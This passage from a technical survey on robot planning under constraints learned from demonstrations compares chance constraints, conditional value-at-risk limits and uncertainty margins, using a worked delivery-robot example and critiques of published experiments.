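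A second experiment used a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move from below a storage shelf to above it. The arm could detect contact but not locate it exactly. The planner had two demonstrations and used 100 shelves sampled from the belief. It completed the task with 8.19 radians of total joint movement, compared with 18.24 for a similar planner that had no demonstrations and did not assume box-shaped obstacles. An optimistic planner, which tried the shortest remaining path each time it hit something, needed 143.31. With imperfect human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, the first planner needed 7.78, so the method still worked here when demonstrations were slightly suboptimal. Each result comes from a single scenario with no measure of spread, and the difference between 8.19 and 18.24 reflects both the demonstrations and the box assumption.

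### Learning a boundary without knowing its shape

A few boxes approximate the shape of a tree or a hillside poorly, and the box method's computing time grows exponentially with the number of boxes. The later Gaussian-process method of Chou and colleagues instead learns a function g of position, where g ≤ 0 means the position is safe and g = 0 marks the boundary.

The method first looks for tight points, which are moments when a demonstration touches the boundary. For each time step, it removes the unknown constraint and checks whether the known ones, such as steering limits, can still explain the demonstrator's path. If they can't, the unknown constraint must have been restricting the path, so g = 0 there. In a test with a simulated car, one demonstration curved only because of the car's dynamics, and the check correctly found no contact with the boundary. But the check misses some true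 contacts, such as when a car drives straight along a flat boundary, because the car would have driven straight without the constraint too.

At each tight point, the constraint exactly balances the demonstrator's wish to cut the corner, so the direction of the shortcut also shows which way the forbidden region lies. The optimality conditions give the direction of g's gradient but not its size, and the direction is enough to determine the boundary's orientation. Two more checks discard points where more than one direction would fit.

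The method then fits a Gaussian process to these zeros and gradients. It can use both because the derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, and the two have a known joint distribution. An extra training term penalises functions that classify the demonstrations as unsafe.

To plan, the method grows a tree of feasible motions from the start position. Whenever it considers a new branch, it takes all K states from the start to the end of that branch. The Gaussian process gives the values of g at these states a joint Gaussian distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The probability that the whole path is safe is

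P(g_1 ≤ 0, …, g_K ≤ 0),

which standard software computes as a multivariate Gaussian distribution function. The planner keeps the branch only if this is at least 1 − ε. The covariances capture how the safety of different states is linked, so the planner doesn't need to divide ε among the steps.

The learned boundaries were usually much more accurate than those of an earlier method that fits boxes. The table gives the percentage of states each method misclassified.

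| Constraint | Wrongly called safe: boxes | Wrongly called safe: Gaussian process | Wrongly called safe: with 2σ margin | Wrongly called unsafe: with 2σ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22.6 | 0.004 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Hills (car) | 5.9 | 1.7 | 0.07 | 64.8 |
| Two boxes (quadrotor) | 0 | 3.2 | 0.19 | 86.6 |
| Tree (quadrotor) | 14.9 | 0.6 | 0.004 | 31.4 |
| Three-link arm | 17.2 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 70.6 |

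The box method was exact when the obstacle consisted of two boxes and the researchers specified this. Otherwise, the Gaussian process wrongly classified far fewer states as safe than the box method did. The last two columns treat a state as safe only if g stays below zero after adding two standard deviations. That nearly eliminates the dangerous errors but rules out most of the hilly map, because the model is very uncertain far from any demonstration. The planner uses the joint probability instead of this margin, but Chou and colleagues report that its plans also stay near the training data, which may restrict the robot needlessly.

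With a required safety probability of 0.9, the planner took about three minutes for the car, 90 seconds for the quadrotor near the tree and two minutes for the arm. The five car plans and six quadrotor plans shown all avoided the true forbidden regions. This is encouraging but is weak evidence of whether 0.9 was the right figure. Eleven independent plans, each with a true safety probability of exactly 0.9, would all be safe 31% of the time, and these plans were not independent because all the plans for a given robot faced the same constraint.

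Later work has improved constraint learning more than planning. The 2025 method of Qiu and colleagues builds on this one by requesting the most informative demonstrations. For the hardest of three constraints in a simulated vehicle test, it cut the share of misclassified points from 5.1% with random requests to 0.4%, and for a quadcopter from 5.8% to 0.8%. A better posterior should let a planner with the same ε use more of the space, but the experiments measured only the accuracy of the learned constraint and did not test plans at a chosen risk level.

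Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that Gaussian-process methods scale poorly with dataset size and require known dynamics. Their method removes both limits by using neural networks for the dynamics and the constraint. However, it produces a single constraint without a probability, so a planner has no probability of violation to compare with ε. For now, the methods that handle the most complex robots do not support chance constraints.

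### When the posterior is wrong

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation under the posterior. The real frequency of violations could be quite different.

The choice of prior can make a large difference to the probability of a violation, even with the same data. Suppose demonstrations fix the near, left and right edges of an obstacle, but its far edge could be anywhere from 1 to 5 metres beyond the near one. Under a uniform prior, a path around the far side, 4.6 metres beyond the near edge, is safe with probability 0.90. Chou and colleagues also tried a prior proportional to the obstacle's size, which lowers this probability to 0.84 and so raises the probability of a violation from 0.10 to 0.16. In their tests, this prior led to more cautious paths.

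Predicted and observed violations can agree even if the planner's belief about the constraint is wrong. In the payload-carrying quadrotor simulation of Chou and colleagues, the two matched closely over 500,000 trials, but every trial drew its true constraint from the planner's own belief. The match shows that the planner computed its probabilities correctly, but it doesn't test whether the belief was accurate. The Gaussian-process method similarly assumes that the true constraint is a sample from the Gaussian process.

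The true constraint may also be missing from the belief. In the arm experiment, the planner started with a belief over single boxes, and the arm hit a second box on the lower shelf. The method recovered only after the collision, when it found that no single box could explain both the collision and the demonstrations, and added another box to its model. Obeying every hypothesis would not have prevented the collision either, since none included the second box.

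Some methods for learning from safe behaviour don't produce a probability. Chen and colleagues combine a prior from an AI model with distances seen in human videos, and say that the absolute value of the resulting risk has no physical meaning. They also soften the prior as objects move apart, because the plain product of prior and likelihood was too cautious. Their score can rank paths by risk, but capping it at 0.10 would not cap the probability of a violation at 10%.

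A planner can use examples of failure instead of relying on a prior. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) showed people a robot's behaviour, often in simulation, and had them stop any run that became unsafe. The method marks every state within a chosen distance of a stopping point as suspect. The distance is set so that the suspect region contains, on average, at least 1 − ε of future stopping points, whatever their distribution. The researchers used the region to make a quadcopter's controller more cautious, and reported improved safety in a hardware test of 30 flights over six navigation tasks.

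The guarantee needs no prior, but it limits the share of unsafe runs that the warning system misses, whereas a chance constraint limits the probability of a violation. If a policy is unsafe in 5% of runs and ε is 0.10, at most 0.5% of runs are unsafe without a warning. If the policy is unsafe in half its runs, the limit is 5%. The guarantee also applies only to the policy that people watched, and a planner that picks a new route could fail in new places. It requires data on failures, too. With ε = 0.10 and fewer than nine failures, the formula can guarantee coverage only by marking every state as suspect. A delivery company that can't simulate its site's unwritten rules would have to break them to collect this data.

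When a planner depends on a posterior, a simple precaution is to check how wrong the prior would have to be to change the plan. With ε = 0.10, multiplying the prior weight of H3 by 1.3 raises its posterior probability from 0.08 to just over 0.10, and the robot should then take the ramp instead of the courtyard. With ε = 0.05, the prior weight of H4 would have to be about 2.6 times larger for the robot to take the detour instead of the ramp. Few people could defend a prior to within 30%, so the choice of the courtyard is fragile. The choice of the ramp is more robust, though far from certain.

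### Violations of different sizes

Even with a perfect posterior, a chance constraint treats a slight excess over the budget the same as a disaster. In the delivery example, the budget is 1, and the corridor costs 2 when it is forbidden, while the courtyard costs 10. With ε = 0.10, the robot rejects the corridor and accepts the courtyard. This cuts the probability of a violation from 0.38 to 0.08, but it raises the mean cost from 0.76 to 0.80 and nearly doubles the expected amount over budget, from 0.38 × 1 = 0.38 to 0.08 × 9 = 0.72. The robot would make the same choice even if the courtyard's cost under H3 were 1,000.

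This matters less when all violations are about equally bad, as in the maze and arm experiments, where a path either hit an obstacle or didn't and the probability of a violation captures most of the relevant information. It matters much more when one posterior covers both minor and serious rules, as it would for a robot that might scuff a floor or injure a person.

A designer can respond by lowering ε to 0.05. The robot then takes the ramp, which has a mean cost of only 0.08. But a single ε has to be low enough for the worst violation on the list, so the robot is equally strict about trivial ones. The designer can avoid this by using more than one cap, such as a 0.40 probability of exceeding a cost of 1 and a 0.01 probability of exceeding a cost of 5. The courtyard exceeds the second cap and the corridor meets both, so the robot takes the corridor and accepts a fairly likely but mild violation.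 If the designer considers that too lax, lowering the first cap to 0.10 makes the robot take the ramp.

Capping the probability of exceeding each of several cost thresholds gives the designer some control over severity, and each probability remains easy to interpret. However, the designer must choose every threshold, and the planner still ignores differences above the highest one, so with a top threshold of 5 it treats costs of 6 and 600 the same.

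## Capping the average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst 1 − β share of outcomes, where β is a confidence level between 0 and 1. A planner that keeps CVaR within the cost budget accounts for how bad a violation would be as well as how likely it is. In the delivery example with β = 0.90, the average cost in the worst tenth of the posterior is 2 for the corridor, 8 for the courtyard, 0.8 for the ramp and 0 for the detour. The budget is 1, so the robot takes the ramp, a 20-minute trip. Under a chance constraint with ε = 0.10, it would take the courtyard.

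### Counting severity

The courtyard has a cost of 10 if H3 is true, which has probability 0.08. The worst tenth of the posterior therefore contains all of H3 plus another 0.02 of probability at zero cost, and its average is (0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.10 = 8. If the cost under H3 were 1,000, the average would be 800, while the probability of a violation would still be 0.08. A cap on this average therefore accounts for the size of a violation, and the designer doesn't have to choose a separate cap for each size.

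The confidence level β determines how cautious the planner is. At β = 0, the worst share is the whole posterior, so CVaR equals the mean. As β approaches 1, CVaR approaches the highest cost under any hypothesis with nonzero probability, which is the worst case.

| β | Corridor | Courtyard | Ramp | Detour | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0 | Corridor |
| 0.50 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 0.16 | 0 | Ramp |
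| 0.90 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | Ramp |
| 0.95 | 2 | 10 | 1.6 | 0 | Detour |
| 0.99 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 | Detour |

The robot switches from the corridor to the ramp when β passes 0.24, and from the ramp to the detour when β passes 0.92. It never takes the courtyard, because the courtyard exceeds the budget once β passes 0.20, and until then the faster corridor is also acceptable. Under a chance constraint, the robot would take the courtyard for every ε from 0.08 up to 0.38.

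CVaR is also easier to optimise, because it is convex. If two policies both keep CVaR within the budget, so does any random mixture of them, and a solver that finds a local optimum has found the global one. Chance constraints are not always convex. With ε = 0.09, the courtyard and the ramp both qualify, with violation probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02. But a policy that tosses a coin between them has an expected cost of 5 under H3 and 2 under H4. Both costs exceed the budget, so its violation probability is 0.10 and it doesn't qualify. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, note that even simple-looking chance constraints can be intractable, either because the set of acceptable solutions is not convex or because the probability itself is hard to compute.

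### The formula and the linear program

Calculating CVaR from its definition requires finding where the worst share begins, which depends on the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, who were working on investment portfolios, found a formula that avoids this step:

CVaR_β(Z) = min over η of { η + E[(Z − η)^+] / (1 − β) }

Here Z is the uncertain cost, η is a threshold, and (Z − η)^+ is the amount by which Z exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. Raising η by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(Z > η) / (1 − β) times as much. Raising η therefore lowers the sum until the probability of exceeding η falls to 1 − β, which is where the worst share begins. The second term then adds the average excess within that share. For the ramp at β = 0.90, the best threshold is η = 0, which gives a CVaR of 0 + 0.02 ×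 4 / 0.10 = 0.8. For the corridor, the best threshold is η = 2, which the cost never exceeds, so CVaR is 2.

The 1999 paper assumes that costs vary continuously, which is false when there are only a few hypotheses. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* later extended the theory to discrete distributions like the one in the delivery example.

With this formula, a planner can solve a CVaR-constrained problem as a linear program. Suppose it has drawn N cost functions c_1, …, c_N from the posterior. As before, a policy's expected cost under each sample is linear in its occupancy measure x. Replacing the expectation in the formula with an average over samples gives the constraint

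η + (1 / (N(1 − β))) Σ_i (Σ c_i(s, a) x(s, a) − η)^+ ≤ d.

The only nonlinear part is the (·)^+. To remove it, the planner introduces a slack variable u_i for each sample and requires u_i to be at least zero and at least the excess. The full program is:

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

- Σ_a x(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′
- u_i ≥ Σ c_i(s, a) x(s, a) − η for every sample i
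- η + (1 / (N(1 − β))) Σ_i u_i ≤ d
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 and u_i ≥ 0

The first line, where ρ is the distribution of starting states, ensures that x is the occupancy measure of a real policy. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the matching equations for tasks of fixed length. Making a slack variable larger than the excess never helps, because it only makes the budget harder to meet. The program also doesn't need to minimise over η, because if any η satisfies the budget line, then the minimum over η, which is CVaR, is also within the budget. To recover the policy, the planner divides x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in state s.

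For the 100-cell grid from the sampling example, 1,000 samples add 1,000 slack variables and one threshold to the 500 entries of x, which is still a small problem for a modern solver. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same threshold formula to limit CVaR over a posterior on constraint parameters, and presents this constraint alongside mean-based and chance-constrained versions.

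With only four hypotheses, the planner can use the posterior probabilities directly instead of sampling. If the delivery robot were allowed to randomise, the best policy at β = 0.90 would take the ramp on 75% of trips and the corridor on the rest, for an average of 17.5 minutes. The policy's expected cost is 0 under H1, 0.5 under H2 and H3, and 3 under H4. Only the cost under H4 exceeds the threshold η = 0.5, so CVaR is 0.5 + 0.02 × 2.5 / 0.10 = 1, which equals the budget.

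Sampling makes the estimate noisy, because only the worst 1 − β share of the samples contributes to it. With 100 samples and β = 0.90, the ramp's estimated CVaR is 0.4 times the number of samples in which H4 holds. Three or more such samples push it over the budget. This happens with probability 0.32, so about a third of robots would take the detour because of an unlucky draw. With 1,000 samples, the probability falls to about 0.11. Methods that learn by trial and error have the same problem. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that the gradients these methods use to reduce CVaR can become noisier in proportion to 1 / (1 − β).

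### How a CVaR limit relates to a chance constraint

If CVaR at level β is at most d, then the policy meets the budget with probability at least β. If the policy exceeded d with probability greater than 1 − β, every outcome in the worst 1 − β share would exceed d, and so would their average, which is the CVaR. A CVaR limit at β = 0.90 therefore guarantees a chance constraint with ε = 0.10.

The converse is false. The courtyard stays within budget with probability 0.92, above the 0.90 required when ε = 0.10, but its CVaR is 8.

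For designers who care about severity, rejecting the courtyard is the reason to use CVaR. Some designers want only the chance constraint and use CVaR because it is convex, so for them the rejection is an unwanted side effect. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that no approximation in a natural class can reduce this side effect. A chance constraint counts an outcome as 1 if it breaks the limit and 0 otherwise. The approximations in their class replace this jump with a convex function that never lies below it, which gives an upper bound on the violation probability. The tightest bound comes from a function that is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, and the resulting constraint is the CVaR limit.

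### Unknown rules and unlucky runs

The calculations above compute each hypothesis's expected cost, then average over the worst hypotheses. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) define a measure of this kind for returns under uncertain models. They argue that it suits applications such as autonomous driving, where, in their view, the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information.

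CVaR can also be applied to the cost that a run actually incurs, which depends on chance as well as on which hypothesis is true. The randomised policy above has a CVaR over hypotheses of 1. On any one trip, the probability that it uses the ramp while H4 is true is 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015, at a cost of 4. The probability that it uses the corridor while H2 or H3 is true is 0.25 × 0.38 = 0.095, at a cost of 2. The worst tenth of trips therefore has an average cost of (0.015 × 4 + 0.085 × 2) / 0.10 = 2.3, more than twice the budget. CVaR of the realised cost is never lower than CVaR over hypotheses, because the latter averages over chance first, which can only smooth out extremes.

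Most research on CVaR in reinforcement learning applies it to realised cost and assumes that the constraint is known. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), for example, formulates CVaR limits and chance constraints on the cost of a run. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms that constrain only the average cost. On three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25, the worst tenth of runs cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. One algorithm had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth averaged 139. CVaR over hypotheses would not have detected these high-cost runs, because it equals the expected cost when there is a single known constraint.

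Realised cost is harder to plan for because the best action can depend on how much cost the run has already incurred. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) therefore adds the running cost to the state and solves a separate linear program for each of several thresholds.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the realised return of an agent that is also unsure of its environment's dynamics. The paper proves that this CVaR equals the expected return against an imaginary adversary that can change probabilities by a limited amount. At β = 0.90, the adversary can make any complete course of events up to ten times more likely. For example, it could make a bad model five times more likely and bad luck within that model twice as likely. One number covers both kinds of uncertainty, so the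 designer can't set the caution for each separately. For the delivery robot, which causes the same violations on every trip if it has the rules wrong, CVaR over hypotheses seems the better choice. If a single bad run could do permanent harm, the designer should limit realised cost instead.

### An arm, a box and an uncertain slot

*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) describes a controller that limits CVaR while the exact constraint is unknown. A simulated robot arm must insert a box into a partly filled bookcase slot. The slot leaves 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, but the arm's initial estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm. The unknown parameter θ is the slot's position and width. The planning problem is similar to planning with constraints learned from demonstrations, because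 θ is fixed and determines which movements are safe, but here the arm learns about θ from camera images.

The controller represents its belief with 16 weighted particles, each a complete guess at θ. After each image, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that image under the particle's guess, then rescales the weights to sum to one. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it draws a new set from the old one.

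A function h(x, θ) gives the safety margin in state x, and is negative when the state is unsafe. In this task it is the smallest of three quantities: the clearance beyond a 2 mm buffer, the amount by which the contact force is below its limit, and the amount by which the load on the grasp is below its limit. The margin M of a planned trajectory is its lowest value of h, so M records the deepest violation but not how long it lasts. The controller minimises a combination of the mean and CVaR of the task cost, subject to

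CVaR_β(−M) ≤ 0.

By the argument two subsections earlier, this implies that the trajectory is safe with probability at least β. Enwerem and his co-authors prove this and also derive a weaker bound for a controller that replans repeatedly.

Solving this problem exactly would take too long, so the controller approximates the solution by sampling. At each step it creates 64 variations on its current plan and simulates each one 0.6 seconds ahead under all 16 particles. It scores each variation, with a heavy penalty if the estimated CVaR is above zero. It then averages the variations, giving much more weight to those with good scores, and carries out the first action of the result. The proof applies only to the exact problem. Enwerem and his co-authors state that the sampled controller does not guarantee that the hard constraint is met, because it uses finitely many samples and a penalty.

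They ran 11 randomised trials at each confidence level:

| | β = 0.50 | β = 0.90 | β = 0.95 | Chance-constrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful placements | 55% | 73% | 82% | 50% |
| Trials with exterior contact | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest contact force (newtons) | 1,118 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest safety margin (mm) | −28.4 | −23.4 | −23.4 | −28.2 |

More caution went with more success, probably because a collision during insertion made the arm retract without placing the box. At β = 0.95 the arm succeeded in 82% of trials with no contact violations, compared with 55% at β = 0.50, which the paper calls the risk-neutral setting. (It still averages over the worst half of outcomes, so it is slightly more cautious than the mean.)

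The difference between 82% and 55% is only three trials (nine successes against six). If the setting had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 18% of the time. The evidence on contact is somewhat stronger, with three contacts in 11 trials at β = 0.50 and none in 22 trials at the two higher levels. The experiment raised the confidence levels for task cost and safety together, so the improvement may not come from the safety constraint alone.

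The comparison with the baseline shows little about how CVaR compares with chance constraints. The baseline plans as if θ were equal to its posterior mean and allows a small violation of the margin under that single value. This is closer to planning on a mean constraint than to using a chance constraint, because the baseline doesn't compute a probability of violation over the belief. Enwerem and colleagues acknowledge that they compared complete controllers and did not isolate the effect of either use of CVaR.

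The lowest margin in every column is negative, which is a violation under the paper's definition, so a run could avoid contact and still violate the constraint. The controller's estimate of CVaR was below zero at all three levels, including β = 0.50, where the largest force exceeded 1,000 newtons. With 16 particles, the estimate at β = 0.95 comes from the single worst particle and the one at β = 0.90 from the worst two, so these estimates could easily miss a rare but serious possibility. The controller also took about 1.2 seconds on a single processor core to choose each 50-millisecond action, which is 24 times too slow for real-time use.

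### Training a policy with a CVaR limit

A linear program needs a list of states and actions. For problems too large for that, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, show how to train a neural network with ordinary reinforcement learning. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that, for costs, have the form

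min over η of { η + E[g(Z − η)] }.

Setting g(z) = z^+ / (1 − β) gives CVaR, and g(z) = z gives the mean. Once η is fixed, the constraint becomes a limit on expected cost, with each step's cost c replaced by η + (c − η)^+ / (1 − β), so any standard algorithm can train a policy under it. An outer loop makes small changes to η and to the penalty for exceeding the budget, then runs the training algorithm again. Lee and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has the same optimum as the constrained one if some policy strictly satisfies the constraints for every η near the best value. In practice, the search may find only a local optimum.

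In their method, Z is the cost of a single step, so the method limits the average cost of a policy's worst steps, not its worst runs or the worst hypotheses. To adapt it to inferred constraints, a trainer could fix η, estimate the policy's expected cost under each sampled hypothesis, and penalise the policy only for hypotheses where that cost exceeds η. This would use the same formula as the linear program, but the experiments did not test it.

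On four simulated navigation tasks, the trained agents had zero cost over their last ten evaluation runs, while the unconstrained agents' costs averaged between 38 and 207. Reward fell from 60 to 39 on one task and from 24 to 2.6 on another, but rose slightly on a task where the unconstrained agent had learned little. Lee and colleagues note that training is slower than with risk-neutral methods because each update of η and the penalty requires finding another approximately optimal policy.

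Ten runs provide little information about a tail, because an agent that has a costly run one time in ten has a 35% chance of having none in ten runs. Tetteh and Fleming used 100 runs per policy and got much less encouraging results on a navigation task from the same benchmark. They tried four families of stronger constraints, including one that estimates CVaR for each state and action. None of their 17 policies brought the average cost of the worst tenth of runs within the budget of 25. As they tightened the constraints, reward fell towards zero while that average stayed above about 130. They did not test the method of Lee and colleagues, so the two results don't directly conflict. On locomotion tasks, several methods controlled the tail without losing the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding.

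Risk aversion can also interfere with learning. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with a CVaR limit in a grid that had a short, risky path and a long, safe one, and the agent took neither. They attribute this to the agent overestimating the safe path's cost and not exploring enough to correct the estimate. When they encouraged it to explore actions whose costs were uncertain, it learned to take the safe path. A planner that already has a posterior and a model of the site can avoid this problem by solving for the policy directly.

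### Errors in small probabilities

CVaR depends most on the unlikely hypotheses, whose probabilities are often the least reliable, but it provides some protection against errors in those probabilities. CVaR at level β equals the highest mean cost under any reweighting of the posterior that multiplies no hypothesis's probability by more than 1 / (1 − β), which is 10 at β = 0.90. For the ramp, the worst reweighting raises the probability of H4 from 0.02 to 0.20 and gives a mean cost of 0.8. The mean cost therefore stays within budget even if the posterior understates H4's probability tenfold.

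The protection covers only the mean. Multiplying H4's prior weight by about 1.26 is enough to push its probability past 0.025, and the ramp's CVaR then exceeds the budget. A hypothesis with zero probability also stays at zero, whatever the factor.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing the single estimated distribution with a credal set, which contains every distribution that is plausible given the data. The method then chooses the decision whose worst case over that set is least bad. Suppose the evidence about the delivery site is consistent with any probability of H4 between 0.01 and 0.04. The ramp's CVaR would then lie between 0.4 and 1.6, and a robot using this method would take the detour. In tests on classification and reinforcement learning, the method avoided catastrophic decisions while reducing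 average performance only slightly.

The approach is likely to be more restrictive with inferred constraints. The set widens as relevant data become scarcer, and demonstrations provide almost no data about places that nobody had a reason to visit. If the set is wide enough, the planner must again satisfy every hypothesized constraint.

### Constraints with no scale of severity

Many inferred constraints are yes-or-no. The courtyard is either off limits or it isn't, and the demonstrations don't assign a number to how bad it would be to enter. If a violation costs 1 and anything else costs 0, CVaR depends only on the violation probability p:

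CVaR_β = min(1, p / (1 − β))

If p is at least 1 − β, the worst share consists entirely of violations and averages 1. Otherwise, violations make up p / (1 − β) of it. With a budget of zero, p must be zero, so the planner obeys every hypothesis with nonzero probability. A budget d between 0 and 1 gives the chance constraint p ≤ ε, with ε = d(1 − β). A budget of 1 or more permits everything.

For yes-or-no rules and policies that don't randomise, CVaR therefore adds nothing to the choice of route, and it makes the setting harder to interpret. For example, β = 0.90 with d = 0.4 sets the same limit as β = 0.95 with d = 0.8, because both give ε = 0.04. With yes-or-no costs, the delivery robot would take the ramp under either setting. With β = 0.90 and d = 0.9, it would take the courtyard, which CVaR ruled out when a violation there had a cost of 10. A designer should probably choose ε directly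 here.

The objection is weaker when a policy can break the same rule to different degrees. If the robot randomises, its expected cost under a hypothesis is the probability that a trip breaks the rule, which can range from 0 to 1. CVaR then rates a policy that enters the courtyard on 1% of trips as less serious than one that enters every day, and the linear program still works. Physical limits often have a scale too, such as millimetres of clearance or newtons of force. But the bookcase experiment took the minimum of a distance and two forces, so the severity it assigned to a violation depended partly on the choice of units.

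When the designer has to supply the scale, the plan can depend heavily on it. The ramp is acceptable at β = 0.90 only if its cost under H4 is at most 5. The example sets this cost at 4, but a designer who chose 6 would send the robot on the 40-minute detour. Demonstrators who always obey a rule provide little evidence about the right number. The length of the detours they accept gives at best a lower bound on how much they want to avoid a violation. People's rankings of good and bad behaviour, which Papadimitriou and Brown use to infer constraints, are more promising because they can include violations of different severity.

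## Adding a safety margin to the estimated cost

A pessimistic cost estimate is a policy's estimated cost plus κ times a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The planner requires the sum to stay within the budget, so a policy with an uncertain cost needs a lower estimate to qualify. In the delivery example, the uncertainty can be the standard deviation of a route's cost across the four hypotheses:

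| Route | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Pessimistic cost, κ = 1 | Pessimistic cost, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.73 | 2.70 |
| Courtyard | 0.80 | 2.71 | 3.51 | 6.23 |
| Ramp | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.20 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The budget is 1, so the robot takes the ramp when κ = 1 and the detour when κ = 2. It switches from the corridor to the ramp at κ = 0.25 and from the ramp to the detour at κ = 1.64.

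### Training with a margin

A robot that steers by camera has far too many states for a linear program, so its designers usually train a neural network by trial and error, improving it in small steps. This training requires only an estimate of the current behaviour's cost, and adding a margin just increases that estimate. A margin also doesn't require a list of hypotheses, so it can be used with methods that don't provide one, such as Xu and Liu's dropout method.

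Most of these methods use a primal-dual scheme. Let Ĉ(π) be the estimated cost of policy π and U(π) its uncertainty. The scheme looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of { J(π) − λ (Ĉ(π) + κ U(π) − d) }

by alternating between two steps. One step improves the policy while holding λ fixed. The other changes λ in proportion to how far the policy is over or under budget:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (Ĉ(π) + κ U(π) − d)),

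where α is a step size. The multiplier λ is the price of cost in units of reward. It rises while the policy is over budget and falls while the policy is under it.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward is minus its trip time in minutes, with κ = 1, α = 1 and λ = 9. The corridor scores −10 − 9 × 0.73 = −16.6 and the ramp scores −20 + 9 × 0.36 = −16.8, so the robot takes the corridor. The corridor is 0.73 over budget, so λ rises to 9.73. The corridor now scores −17.1 and the ramp −16.5, so the robot switches to the ramp.

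With only four fixed routes, λ doesn't converge. The ramp is 0.36 under budget, so the next two updates lower λ to 9.37 and then 9.01, and the robot goes back to the corridor. Over many updates, it uses the corridor about a third of the time. A neural network policy usually changes more gradually, but a designer should still check the final policy against the limit, because the updates only push the policy towards the limit.

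### What κ means

Unlike ε, κ does not directly specify a probability. If the mean plus κ standard deviations is within budget, the probability of exceeding the budget is at most 1 / (1 + κ²), whatever the distribution. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 0.10 this way requires κ = 3. The robot then takes the detour, even though the ramp's violation probability is only 0.02. If costs followed a normal distribution, κ = 1.28 would be enough. But a posterior over rules often puts most of its weight on no cost and a little on a large one, which is far from normal. Confidence-aware constraint learning avoids the problem by taking a confidence level as its input.

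The standard deviation also penalises costs that are lower than expected. Suppose a route costs exactly 1 under every hypothesis, so that it just meets the budget. If its cost under H4 falls to 0, the mean drops to 0.98, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.14, and with κ = 1 the pessimistic cost becomes 1.12. The planner then rejects the route because its cost fell under one hypothesis. This can't happen with CVaR, because lowering a cost never raises the average of the worst outcomes.

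### Adding up margins step by step

Many algorithms add a margin to the cost of every step, because reinforcement learning already works with costs per step. The sum of these margins can greatly overstate the uncertainty about the cost of a whole trip.

Suppose exactly one of the ten cells in an aisle is forbidden, each cell is equally likely to be the forbidden one, and entering it costs 1. Driving the whole aisle costs exactly 1 whichever cell is forbidden, so the total is certain and the trip is within budget. But each cell on its own has a mean cost of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With κ = 1, each cell's pessimistic cost is 0.4, and the ten add up to 4.

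The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, and the two are equal when the steps' costs rise and fall together. If the ramp had four cells that each cost 1 under H4, each would have a standard deviation of 0.14, and the total of 0.56 would be correct. Step-by-step margins are therefore accurate when one rule covers the whole route, and too large when different hypotheses forbid different parts of it.

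Researchers have reduced this error for uncertain dynamics. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) passes variance back from later steps to earlier ones, which gives an upper bound on the variance of a policy's total reward. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) derives an equation for the exact variance under certain assumptions, and *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that the exact equation never adds more uncertainty at a step than the earlier bound does. These methods may not be enough for inferred constraints, because a single rule can determine the cost of places far apart, and an equation that carries only variances from step to step can't represent that connection.

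A more direct solution is to draw complete cost functions from the posterior, calculate the policy's total cost under each, and measure the spread of the totals. In the aisle, every sample gives a total of 1, so the margin is zero. However, the planner has to evaluate each policy once per sample.

Some designers accept an overestimate of the cost because it is easier to compute. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot whose dynamics are uncertain. Finding the worst total cost over all plausible dynamics is intractable, so the paper adds a penalty to each step's cost and proves that the result is an upper bound. In the proof, the penalty includes a factor of γ / (1 − γ), which is 99 for a discount factor of 0.99. The robot uses the bound to decide when to hand control to a policy already known to be safe.

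### Margins that shrink with experience

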